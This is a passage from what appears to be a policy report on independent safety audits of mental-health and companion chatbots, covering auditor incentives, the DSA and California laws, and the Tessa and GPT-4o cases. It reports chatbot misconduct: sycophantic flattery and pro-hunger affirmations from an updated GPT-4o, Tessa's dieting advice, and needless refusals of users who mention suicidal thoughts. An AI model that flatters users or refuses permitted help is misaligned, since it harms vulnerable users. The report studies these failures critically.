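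Case reports describe single patients in more depth. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* attributes the patient's illness mainly to drugs, not the chatbot, but still describes the chatbot as having affected how the patient behaved and engaged with treatment. Pierre and colleagues published another case, of psychosis that first appeared during chatbot use. Although a case like that can prove that psychosis sometimes begins during chatbot use, it can't show that the patient would have stayed well without the chatbot.

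A case would be more persuasive if the patient's delusions faded when they stopped chatting and returned when they resumed. Even then, something else might explain the change, because patients often start medication, sleep more and stop using drugs at about the same time as they stop chatting. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* reasonably concludes that the existing reports can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. This doesn't mean chatbots are harmless, since nobody has yet done a study that could have detected the effect. Researchers could compare past chatbot use between people with a first episode of psychosis and similar people who stayed well, or follow a large population over several years.

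### Why an audit should count benefits

The evidence of benefit has similar gaps, but it is too strong to ignore. In Therabot's trial, people who used the chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. Stamatis and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which conversational AI reduced symptoms of depression and distress. In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. That finding rests on users' own accounts with no comparison group, like most of the evidence of harm, so it deserves some weight if the donated logs do. The effects may be modest. According to *Lost in Delusion* (2026), earlier chatbots such as Woebot reduced symptoms in the short term, but reviewers found limited advantage over control groups that received some other activity.

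A chatbot that refuses to talk gets the best score on an audit that counts only harmful replies. In one question from the 30-question test, a person says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. Grok's website didn't answer it directly in any of 100 attempts. It would get a perfect score on this question if the audit treated every direct answer as a risk. Cantor and colleagues point out that the right reply to such a question is a direct answer with crisis resources, and that refusing to engage may do harm.

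Ash had the lowest rate of direct answers in Stamatis's tests, but it answered only about 5% of the very-low-risk questions, such as which state has the highest suicide rate. Chatbots can also overreact. In one study from the GPT-4o era, the model recommended hospitalization for every veteran it assessed, even in mild cases.

Talking about suicidal thoughts can help people, as Moore, Anthis and colleagues note, and a user whose chatbot refuses to discuss them may not try again with a human. In one of Ash's three recorded failures, the chatbot talked a user through an urge to self-harm without giving a crisis line. This failed the researchers' criteria, but the user left feedback saying that the urge had gone away.

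Test designers can correct for this. VERA-MH marks a chatbot down for raising an alarm when there is no sign of risk and for needlessly repeating safety questions. In K-Bench, 40 of the 200 simulated patients are in no danger. An auditor could go further and report both how often the chatbot gave a dangerous reply and how often it failed to help somebody it could safely have helped.

### What would link scores to outcomes

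No published study appears to have compared chatbots' test scores with what later happened to their users. Bentley and colleagues say they don't know whether VERA-MH results carry over to user outcomes, and Vowels and colleagues say K-Bench didn't measure any. Simulated users can't provide this evidence. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models played the patients and researchers tracked their condition with psychiatric questionnaires. In that experiment, 34.4% of conversations with popular character chatbots led to psychological deterioration, but nobody knows whether a model's answers on a depression scale change as a person's would.

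A proper study would need several versions of a chatbot with clearly different test scores. Comparing only two could show which is safer, but not whether the score generally predicts safety. Researchers would have to assign the versions at random, because people who choose a cautious chatbot may differ from people who choose a permissive one. They couldn't ethically give anyone a version they believed to be dangerous, but they could work with an operator that is gradually introducing a new safeguard and randomly select who gets it first.

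The researchers would also have to assess users before the study and follow them for months, including those who stop using the chatbot, since chat logs won't show what happens to a person who quits in despair. They would have to measure outcomes outside the chat, through interviews or, with consent, medical records. Clinicians would need to be on call throughout.

The number of people a study needs depends on the outcome it measures. Suppose 20% of distressed users of one version of a chatbot contact a friend, relative or professional within a week, and a better version raises this to 25%. A study would need about 1,100 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suicide attempts are much rarer. If 1% of at-risk users of one version made an attempt within three months and a better version cut this to 0.8%, the study would need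 about 35,000 people per version to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

Few universities could recruit 70,000 people at risk of suicide, but OpenAI could if about one in 17 of the ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week agreed to take part.

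## Who should choose, pay and check the auditor?

OpenAI would have a stake in the result of a study like that. Audits have the same problem on a smaller scale, because the operator holds the records and usually pays the auditor.

An operator that pays for an audit doesn't have to choose the auditor. The state could assign one and bill the operator, or a public agency could do the audit, funded by a levy on the industry. Researchers and charities can also test a chatbot without the operator's consent.

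### What an auditor gains by missing a fault

Suppose an audit firm expects to make $1 million in profit from one operator over the next decade. It discovers that the operator's crisis detector fails late in long chats. Reporting the fault would raise the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, which would cost the firm $300,000 on average. If the firm stays silent and the fault later comes out, it will lose $5 million from lawsuits and the loss of other clients. The firm therefore makes more money on average by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below 6% ($300,000 ÷ $5 million).

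In general, an auditor profits from staying silent about a problem when d × F > q × L. F is the future profit from the client, d is how much reporting the problem adds to the chance of losing that profit, q is the chance that the silence is exposed, and L is the auditor's loss if it is. A legislature can reduce d by taking the choice of auditor away from the operator. It can raise q by having someone recheck audits or by publishing them, and it can raise L by punishing bad audits.

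Few auditors would consciously make this calculation, but the incentives also affect how many conversations they test. An auditor who tests 50 long conversations instead of 500 can miss a fault without meaning to.

| Arrangement | If the auditor finds a fault | If the auditor misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator picks and pays | May lose the client, though a reputation for rigour may attract others | Keeps the client and saves work, unless someone exposes the fault |
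| Operator pays, state assigns | Loses no future work | Saves work for the same fee, but may lose assignments after a recheck |
| Public agency, funded by a levy | Gains little, and may face a long fight with a large company | Avoids the fight, but takes some of the blame after a death |
| Researcher or charity, uninvited | Gains publicity and perhaps donations, but risks a lawsuit | Has a dull report that few people read |

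A charity has an incentive to find more fault than there is, because a report that parental alerts never arrived will get more attention than one saying they took a few hours to arrive.

### Facebook's privacy assessor

A 2012 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to get an outside assessment of its privacy practices every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, the Daily Herald reported, although the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process. In its report covering 2015 to 2017, PwC found that the privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness".

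Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, collected Facebook users' data without permission from 2014 to 2016, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*. The data came from as many as 87 million people. PwC's clean report covered part of the period when this was happening.

PwC changed its view after the scandal. In June 2019 it told Facebook that it couldn't complete its latest assessment but would have found the controls not effective enough (The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*). Either fear of exposure or an honest reassessment after learning more could explain the change.

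The FTC changed the rules in July 2019, when it also imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook. Under the new order, the FTC (2019) announced, the assessor must do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing and must not rely mainly on what Facebook's managers assert. The agency can approve or remove the assessor. *Facebook’s comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* (Swift, 2021) reports that a new firm, Protiviti, then found significant "gaps and weaknesses" in Facebook's privacy programme. That finding is encouraging, though Protiviti was examining the first six months of a new programme, when gaps would be expected.

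### Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025).

The auditors were often timid. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on what the law means. Where the law required Facebook to act "promptly", EY used Facebook's own definition of the word. An auditor who treated California's law this way would let the operator decide what counts as a "reasonable measure" against encouraging self-harm, and then check whether the operator had met its own standard.

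All three firms also declined to give any opinion on the design, operation and monitoring of the platforms' algorithms, an exclusion that in a chatbot audit would cover the chatbot itself.

X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to conclude that a platform had failed in its duties to assess and reduce risks. X rejected FTI's recommendations and replaced it with BDO, which gave no conclusion on duties the European Commission was investigating. BDO was following advice from an industry group of accounting firms. The reasoning was that the Commission might have evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Holznagel replies that nothing in the law allows auditors to skip these duties. If auditors in America did the same, they could avoid judging ChatGPT's crisis protocol because several states are suing OpenAI over suicide.

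But auditors paid by platforms don't approve everything. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). One failed duty seems to be enough for a negative overall opinion, and only 6% of opinions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. KPMG, which sells these audits, calls this a steady improvement. Some of the fall may be improvement, but part of it came from X, which received no negative opinions on individual duties after it changed auditors.

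A critical auditor doesn't always lose the client. Of the first 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors after the first round. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how FTI has kept Pornhub as a client despite rating it non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. The bigger problem in Europe has been auditors who agree to examine too little.

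ChatGPT will soon be part of this system. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It isn't clear whether the audits will cover conversations that don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system". If the Commission disagrees, an auditor could examine how ChatGPT ranks news sites without reading any conversations about suicide.

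### New York City's hiring tools

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed a yearly independent bias audit before they use certain automated hiring tools, and they must post a summary on their websites. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and researchers found only nineteen published audits in the first six months (*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024)).

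*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) counted 116 audits in 44 reports found by November 2024. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but the audits covered about 2% of them. Some of the rest may be exempt because their tools fall outside the law's definition, but outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law.

The city hasn't been much better at telling them apart. In a December 2025 report on the city's enforcement of the law, the state comptroller identified 17 possible violations among 32 companies, whereas the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they can't complain. Parents would have the same difficulty with an operator that had skipped its audit. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations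 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

The published audits of hiring tools didn't allow for applicants whose race or sex the employer hadn't recorded. Under a common rule of thumb, a tool is suspect if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. Most of the tools seemed to pass, but Gerchick and colleagues showed that many could fail once they allowed for the missing applicants. An audit of a chatbot's child safety would have the same weakness if it left out users whose age the operator hadn't worked out.

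### Assigned auditors and public inspectors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

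This is the most persuasive evidence for letting the state assign auditors. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than a chatbot's reply, which two careful clinicians may judge differently.

Britain has a version of this arrangement for online services. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, can have a "skilled person" report on a company when it suspects the company of breaking the rules or wants to understand its risks. Ofcom can appoint the person itself, and the company pays. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) contrasts these reports with the EU's yearly audits.

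A public agency could instead employ the auditors and charge the industry. If ten operators, each with $500 million in annual revenue, each needed a $1 million audit every two years, a levy of only 0.1% of revenue would cover the audits. But a levy doesn't guarantee independence if companies can choose their inspector. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks paid fees to the agency that supervised them and could switch agencies by changing their charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, a few months before nearly collapsing, and Congress later abolished that agency. A public auditor of chatbots would also have to compete with AI companies for engineers, and a new government could order it to audit something else.

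For routine audits, the best model looks to be Gujarat's, in which operators pay into a fund, the state assigns a private auditor, and a second team rechecks a sample of the work. Charities should also keep testing chatbots independently, since each test raises the chance of exposing a careless audit.

### What AB 1405 requires

Under California's weaker arrangement, AB 1405, operators still choose and pay their auditors, but the state regulates those auditors. The bill covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, including the child safety audits under Adam's Law. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts such an audit must first register with the Government Operations Agency.

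To register, an auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, a list of the laws it audits under, a short description of its services and its standard procedure. The law doesn't require an exam or a minimum qualification. According to the statute's text, reproduced by CalMatters, the agency must state on the register that it doesn't endorse anyone listed.

The independence rules prohibit the obvious conflicts of interest. An auditor can't have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count. It can't audit a system it helped to design. Anyone who worked for the operator on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors can't seek a job with the operator during the audit, but they can start looking the day it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made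 them wait a year.

Nothing in AB 1405 stops an operator from doing what X did and replacing a critical auditor with a gentler one.

The auditor must give the operator a report with its results and, where appropriate, possible remedies for each fault. The report must also list anything the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in its evidence. Disclosing these omissions is probably the most useful duty in the law, because an auditor who never saw a chat log would have to say so. The auditor must keep its supporting documents for 10 years and can't punish employees who report misconduct to the state.

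The agency may investigate such reports. It can refer the case to the attorney general, and it can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own. Adam's Law adds a stronger threat by requiring the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. However, perjury requires a deliberate lie, so it wouldn't cover careless work.

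The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. The accounting firms that dominate audits in Europe could therefore dominate them in California too, and the board handling complaints has no particular knowledge of how a chatbot should answer a suicidal child.

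The California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of the bill premature because nobody had agreed how to judge an auditor's quality, according to Citizen Portal. It warned that a register without clear standards would create distrust. BABL AI, an audit firm that stood to gain business, supported the bill. The Chamber is right that the register will identify auditors without showing how good they are. But the register will also give the state a list from which it can remove bad auditors, and the agency has the power to add professional standards.

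Running the scheme may be expensive for its size. The agency estimated that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford but a university clinic probably couldn't.

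### Who has the skills?

An audit of the assistant that Maya used would need at least five kinds of expertise. A clinician would judge whether its reply to her remark was safe. A specialist in child development would know how a 15-year-old or a 10-year-old is likely to read that reply. A statistician would decide how many conversations to sample and correct for the detector's errors. A machine learning engineer would confirm that the version under test was the one Maya used, and find out whether the model or the filter had failed. A lawyer would work out what the statute requires, a task the first European auditors mostly avoided.

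AB 1405 requires the team as a whole to have the specialised expertise needed for the subject, but nobody has to check this before the audit begins. The DSA requires technical competence and expertise in risk management, which an audit firm can supply without employing any psychiatrists.

Nobody seems to have counted how many suitable auditors exist. California alone may not need many, because the exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue leaves few operators to audit before 2032. But Illinois now requires yearly audits of the biggest AI developers, as Fox-Sowell reports, and Europe's yearly audits use some of the same firms.

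Clinicians' time is likely to run short first. To find 100 real crises in chat logs, an auditor might have to review about 840 flagged users. If two clinicians each spent half an hour on every user, the review would take 840 hours, about five months of full-time work for one person. The clinicians should also have no ties to the industry, unlike those who checked VERA-MH's AI judge.

### People who have been through it

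People who have lived through psychosis, an eating disorder or a suicidal crisis can tell auditors things that clinicians may miss. They can describe how they hid their symptoms, which would help auditors make simulated users less talkative and more realistic. They can also say when a technically correct reply would have made them close the app, and they might suggest private codes like the one an Ash user invented.

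People who have had a mental illness should help write the test conversations and grade some of the replies, but they shouldn't have the final say on safety. One person's illness is a poor guide to another's, and someone who found comfort in a chatbot's agreement may approve of a reply that a psychiatrist thinks would reinforce a delusion. The auditor should publish the patients' and psychiatrists' grades separately so readers can see where the two groups disagree.

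This work can be upsetting, so the auditor should pay people properly, let them skip any conversation and have a clinician available. The auditor should also recruit them, because an operator could pick its most satisfied users.

### What happens when reports stay secret

The DSA makes platforms publish their audit reports, which is how Albert noticed that X had changed auditors and Holznagel found EY's agreement with Meta. Under Adam's Law the full report is confidential, so outsiders might never learn of a similar agreement between an operator and its auditor. The privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained PwC's 2017 report on Facebook through a freedom of information request, but only after the scandal and with parts blacked out.

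Publication also gives companies a reason to care about the result. Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, an advertisement for the firm's services, warns platforms that customers, competitors and the media will see any failure. It then offers an audit that "makes each audit cycle easier", which suggests that the firm is trying to please the platforms.

Operators say they would hold back proprietary information if reports were public, and their trade groups add that engineers would write less candidly about risks. Some secrecy is reasonable. A report shouldn't print the exact wording that gets past a chatbot's suicide safeguards, or quote a conversation that a user's neighbours could recognise. The DSA lets platforms remove confidential details, security weaknesses and anything that could harm users from the public version, as long as they send the complete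 report to the authorities and explain the cuts.

The argument about candour is stronger, because an auditor depends on frank internal documents, but the auditor can read those documents without publishing them. A public report could list the failed requirements and the evidence the auditor couldn't get, along with the number and length of the test conversations and the failure rates.

New York City has no central collection of its hiring audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching employers' websites. Some employers had overwritten the previous year's report with the new one. California could avoid both problems by keeping every report on the auditors' register, along with the fee and the name of the previous auditor.

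## Which chatbots should be audited, and how often?

Even an independent and well-paid auditor will miss a dangerous chatbot if the law doesn't cover it, or if the operator changes it a week after the audit. Legislators therefore have to decide which products need an audit and what should prompt the next one.

### What the maker intends and what the chatbot can do

Under medical device law, whether a product counts as a device depends on its intended use. The federal rule *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR) defines this use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling, so a company's private intentions don't matter.

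California's first companion chatbot law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), defines these chatbots by capability, regardless of whether the operator intended to sell companionship. It covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. Adam's Law uses the same definition, which excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice speakers.

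The two tests give different results for three familiar products. The first is Lantern, the invented therapy app. Device law covers it only if its makers sell or design it as a treatment. California's definition probably covers it even if they don't, as long as Lantern remembers its users and talks to them warmly. A version that ran one exercise and then forgot the user might not meet California's definition.

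Adam's Law also uses device law to limit chatbot therapy for children. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless it is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a device. The FDA has not yet authorised any generative AI device for mental health, so from July 2027 Lantern's makers may have to stop it from treating Californian children until the agency authorises it.

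The second product is a role-play app whose characters include a vampire, a film star and a psychologist. Its maker sells it as entertainment, so device law doesn't cover it, even if users regularly tell the psychologist character about suicidal thoughts. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the FDA's advisers that this is a gray area, in which people use a product differently from how companies market it. California's definition easily covers the app, and the exclusion for games doesn't apply because the characters can discuss mental health.

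The third is a general-purpose assistant with memory, like the one used by Maya, the invented 15-year-old. Device law doesn't cover it either. Eichen and Leong expect California's definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots, as long as they can recall past interactions and meet social needs when a user asks. An operator could try to avoid the law by removing the memory and arguing that its assistant can't sustain a relationship. Memory may matter even more under New York's 2025 law on AI companions, which refers to a chatbot's ability to retain user history, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. But Maya's assistant failed her within a single evening, which it could have done without memory.

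### A test based on who uses the product

Neither test depends on who uses the product. OpenAI estimated that more than a million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning in their chats with ChatGPT. That seems a better reason for an audit than ChatGPT's advertising or design.

American law already sometimes treats how people use a product as evidence of what its maker intends it for. Under the FDA's rule for drugs, which resembles the one for devices, officials can infer intent when a company knows that people use its product for a purpose it doesn't advertise. But a company's knowledge that doctors prescribe an approved drug for another use isn't enough by itself, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Intended Use Regulations*. A chatbot maker would struggle to rely on that limit, because its product is neither approved nor prescribed. Still, the FDA would have to be willing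 to make this argument, and it excluded general-purpose tools from its advisers' 2025 meeting.

A legislature could write a clearer rule, such as requiring an audit when at least 10,000 users a month, or 5% of all users, show signs of a crisis or serious mental illness. ChatGPT would meet the first threshold, and Lantern would meet the second if 3,000 of its 4,000 users had depression. A recipe chatbot with a million users, 100 of them in crisis, would meet neither. A similar rule could count users who are children.

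| Product | Intended use | Capability | Actual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy app | Covered if sold as treatment, often missed if sold as wellness | Probably covered if it remembers users | Covered if enough users are ill |
| Role-play app | Missed | Covered | Covered if enough users are children or in crisis |
| General-purpose assistant with memory | Missed | Probably covered | Covered if it has as many users in crisis as ChatGPT |

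The use test also has problems. A new product has no users to count, and counting people in crisis means scanning private conversations with a detector that makes mistakes. An operator might also avoid counting them. A workable law would use capability to decide which operators must count users in crisis, and would treat any that didn't as having crossed the threshold. New products that met the capability test would need a check before launch.

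### Harmless products and refusals

A wide definition can burden products that endanger nobody. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens* warns that SB 243 could cover harmless website chatbots and virtual assistants, because the main exclusion requires that a bot be used "only" for the listed kinds of work. A museum's chatbot that sells tickets but also jokes with visitors might lose the exclusion. A definition based on intended use is more predictable, since a company knows what it plans to advertise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA not to use the word "device" for software outside the legal definition.

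The museum would have a good argument that California's SB 1119 doesn't cover its chatbot, because the chatbot probably can't sustain a relationship. For products it does cover, SB 1119 reduces the cost by letting one audit cover a set of comparable chatbots and letting an operator reuse an audit done under another law if the scope is substantially similar. Those provisions address most of the complaint about cost, but a small company would still have to pay a lawyer to find out whether the law applies.

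Refusals are a more serious worry. A nervous operator may find it safest to have its chatbot change the subject whenever a child mentions being unhappy, but then a child who wanted to describe abuse would get no help. The statute partly addresses this. Its list of prohibited behaviours makes an exception for giving children suitable information about abuse, neglect, bullying or other unsafe circumstances, and the crisis protocol must offer a referral. But the exception doesn't mention ordinary sadness, and operators must take measures against encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, so a cautious lawyer could still recommend refusing. An auditor can make refusing much less tempting by counting needless refusals as failures.

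### Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders. Researchers built it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. A company now called Cass operated it.

Tessa was tested more thoroughly than most chatbots. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use Tessa or join a waiting list. After six months, concern about weight and shape had fallen slightly more among Tessa's users than among women on the waiting list, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Tessa's users also had about twice the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder. Changes in depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups.

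*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team also reviewed more than 150,000 messages from Tessa's conversations over six months, which took at most 60 hours. The reviewers found that Tessa had praised a user who said she felt best about her body when she was underweight, so they replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral replies. They found only minor errors in 26,305 later comments from users.

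People had written all of this version's replies in advance, and an algorithm helped choose among them. In 2022 Cass added a feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, says NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says the charity never heard about it and wouldn't have approved it. Both accounts appear in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). No published trial seems to have tested the upgraded Tessa.

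There were warnings about Tessa months before NEDA withdrew it on 30 May 2023. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorder organisation complained that it was telling users to choose "healthy" snacks. The wording was quickly removed. Rauws says it was scripted, but the original researchers deny writing it. According to Rauws, NEDA reported another bad answer early in 2023, this time from the generative feature. In May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. Tessa soon advised her to cut calories and lose weight every week. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and it withdrew the chatbot less than a day later. Gizmodo reported that about 2,500 people had used Tessa and that outsiders couldn't tell how many had received similar advice.

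Both Tessa's software and its users had changed. The researchers designed it for women who were at risk of an eating disorder but didn't yet have one, whereas NEDA promoted it to people already struggling with one. A rule requiring a new audit after a software change would have covered the upgrade but not the change in users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested its new version of GPT-4o before launching it, and most of the results looked good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company ran standard tests of ability and behaviour, had experts chat with the model, and checked its answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of its launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI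 gave more weight to the users' approval and began the launch on 24 April.

The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Bloomberg reported that when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT wrote them (*The User Is Always… a Genius!*).

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The company believes the changes together weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy.

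OpenAI watched early use and read users' feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block a launch over bad behaviour even if users liked the model. It also promised to announce subtle updates and planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

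The company responded quickly and gave an unusually frank account, though that account is its own. But going back to the previous version didn't make ChatGPT safe. Adam Raine died on 11 April, before the update. An auditor who checked only whether a new version was worse than the last one would have missed problems that were already there.

### What should trigger a new audit

By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. At that rate, an operator on California's two-year cycle would make about ten major updates between audits. A fixed schedule is easy to enforce, but it can't be the only thing that triggers an audit.

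California therefore adds substantial modification as a trigger. In the commentary *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) suggests that a new model, a memory upgrade or a warmer tone could each qualify. But an early audit depends on the operator's own initial assessment of the risk to children. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, and its tests looked good, so Adam's Law probably wouldn't have required an audit even if it had been in force.

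A legislature could also require an audit after a rise in complaints or a serious incident, such as a suicide attempt soon after a conversation with the chatbot.

| Trigger | New model | Memory feature | Warmer tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Certain, but up to two years late | Late, but long-term effects have time to appear | The tone may have changed again by then |
| Substantial modification | Works if the operator knows about the change | Works, but too early to see effects that take months | The operator may call the change too small |
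| Rise in complaints | Works for faults that users notice | Weak, because dependent users may not complain | Weak, because many users may enjoy it |
| Serious incident | Too late for the first victim | Too late, and the link may be hard to see | Too late, and the link may be hard to see |

An operator that rents its model needs a contract requiring notice of updates, or it may not know when a new model calls for another audit. NEDA's account of its chatbot Tessa shows what can happen without that notice.

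Adding memory gives a chatbot a new function, so it should count as a substantial modification. OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did this broadly. An auditor should examine a memory feature before launch and again some months later, when users have built up long histories.

Changes in tone are the hardest to define in law, so measuring them may work better. The operator could run the same test conversations with the old and new versions and call the auditor if harmful or sycophantic replies rose by more than a set amount. It would need to grade about 2,300 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that harmful replies had doubled from 1% to 2% of conversations.

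Operators should compare each new version of a chatbot with the last version that an auditor examined. Suppose an operator must call the auditor when sycophantic replies become five percentage points more common, and each of five updates adds two points. If the operator compares each version only with the one before, it never has to call the auditor, even though the total rise is ten points. If it compares each version with the last audited one, it has to call the auditor at the third update.

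Complaint counts are most useful for large operators. If an operator normally receives 100 safety complaints a week, chance alone will usually keep the number between 80 and 120, so 140 would justify a closer look. The operator of an app that receives one complaint a month can't use this method and should investigate each complaint.

ChatGPT has so many suicidal users that some will die whatever it writes, so OpenAI can't commission a full audit after every death. It would be more realistic to have a quick independent review of each known death, and a full audit if several reviews find the same fault. For a small companion app, one death should be enough to trigger a full audit.

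### Monitoring between audits

If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day between audits, it will last for half the interval, on average, before the next audit begins. That is six months for yearly audits and a year for California's, which are every two years. OpenAI noticed and reversed its April update in about five days because it was watching how people used ChatGPT.

Continuous monitoring is therefore much faster, and it needn't be expensive for a small chatbot, as Tessa's reviewers showed. Its weakness is that the operator usually decides what to monitor. OpenAI had plenty of data in April 2025, but its user trials didn't measure sycophancy well enough to reveal the problem, a gap that a yearly auditor could have questioned.

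Wayne Goodman, an FDA adviser, asked in November 2025 how often makers should revalidate systems that change continuously. Miguel Amador of the company Complear Health replied that independent bodies, as well as the makers, should take part in the monitoring. The FDA still hasn't set an interval.

Incident reports can reveal cases that the operator's software misses. From July 2027, SB 1119 requires operators that admit children to accept safety incident reports from third parties, such as teachers. But no report automatically leads to an audit. The statute doesn't require an operator to tell the attorney general even when it learns that a child has died because of its chatbot's conversations.

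American law is stricter for medical devices, whose makers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their product may have caused or contributed to. The word "may" would be useful in a rule for chatbots, because an operator couldn't wait for a court to decide whether the chatbot played a part in a suicide before reporting it.

Monitoring and incident reports would also give a yearly auditor something specific to check. The auditor could take conversations with a model known to have failed, such as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, feed them into a copy of the operator's monitoring system at a realistic rate, and time how long the system takes to raise an alarm.
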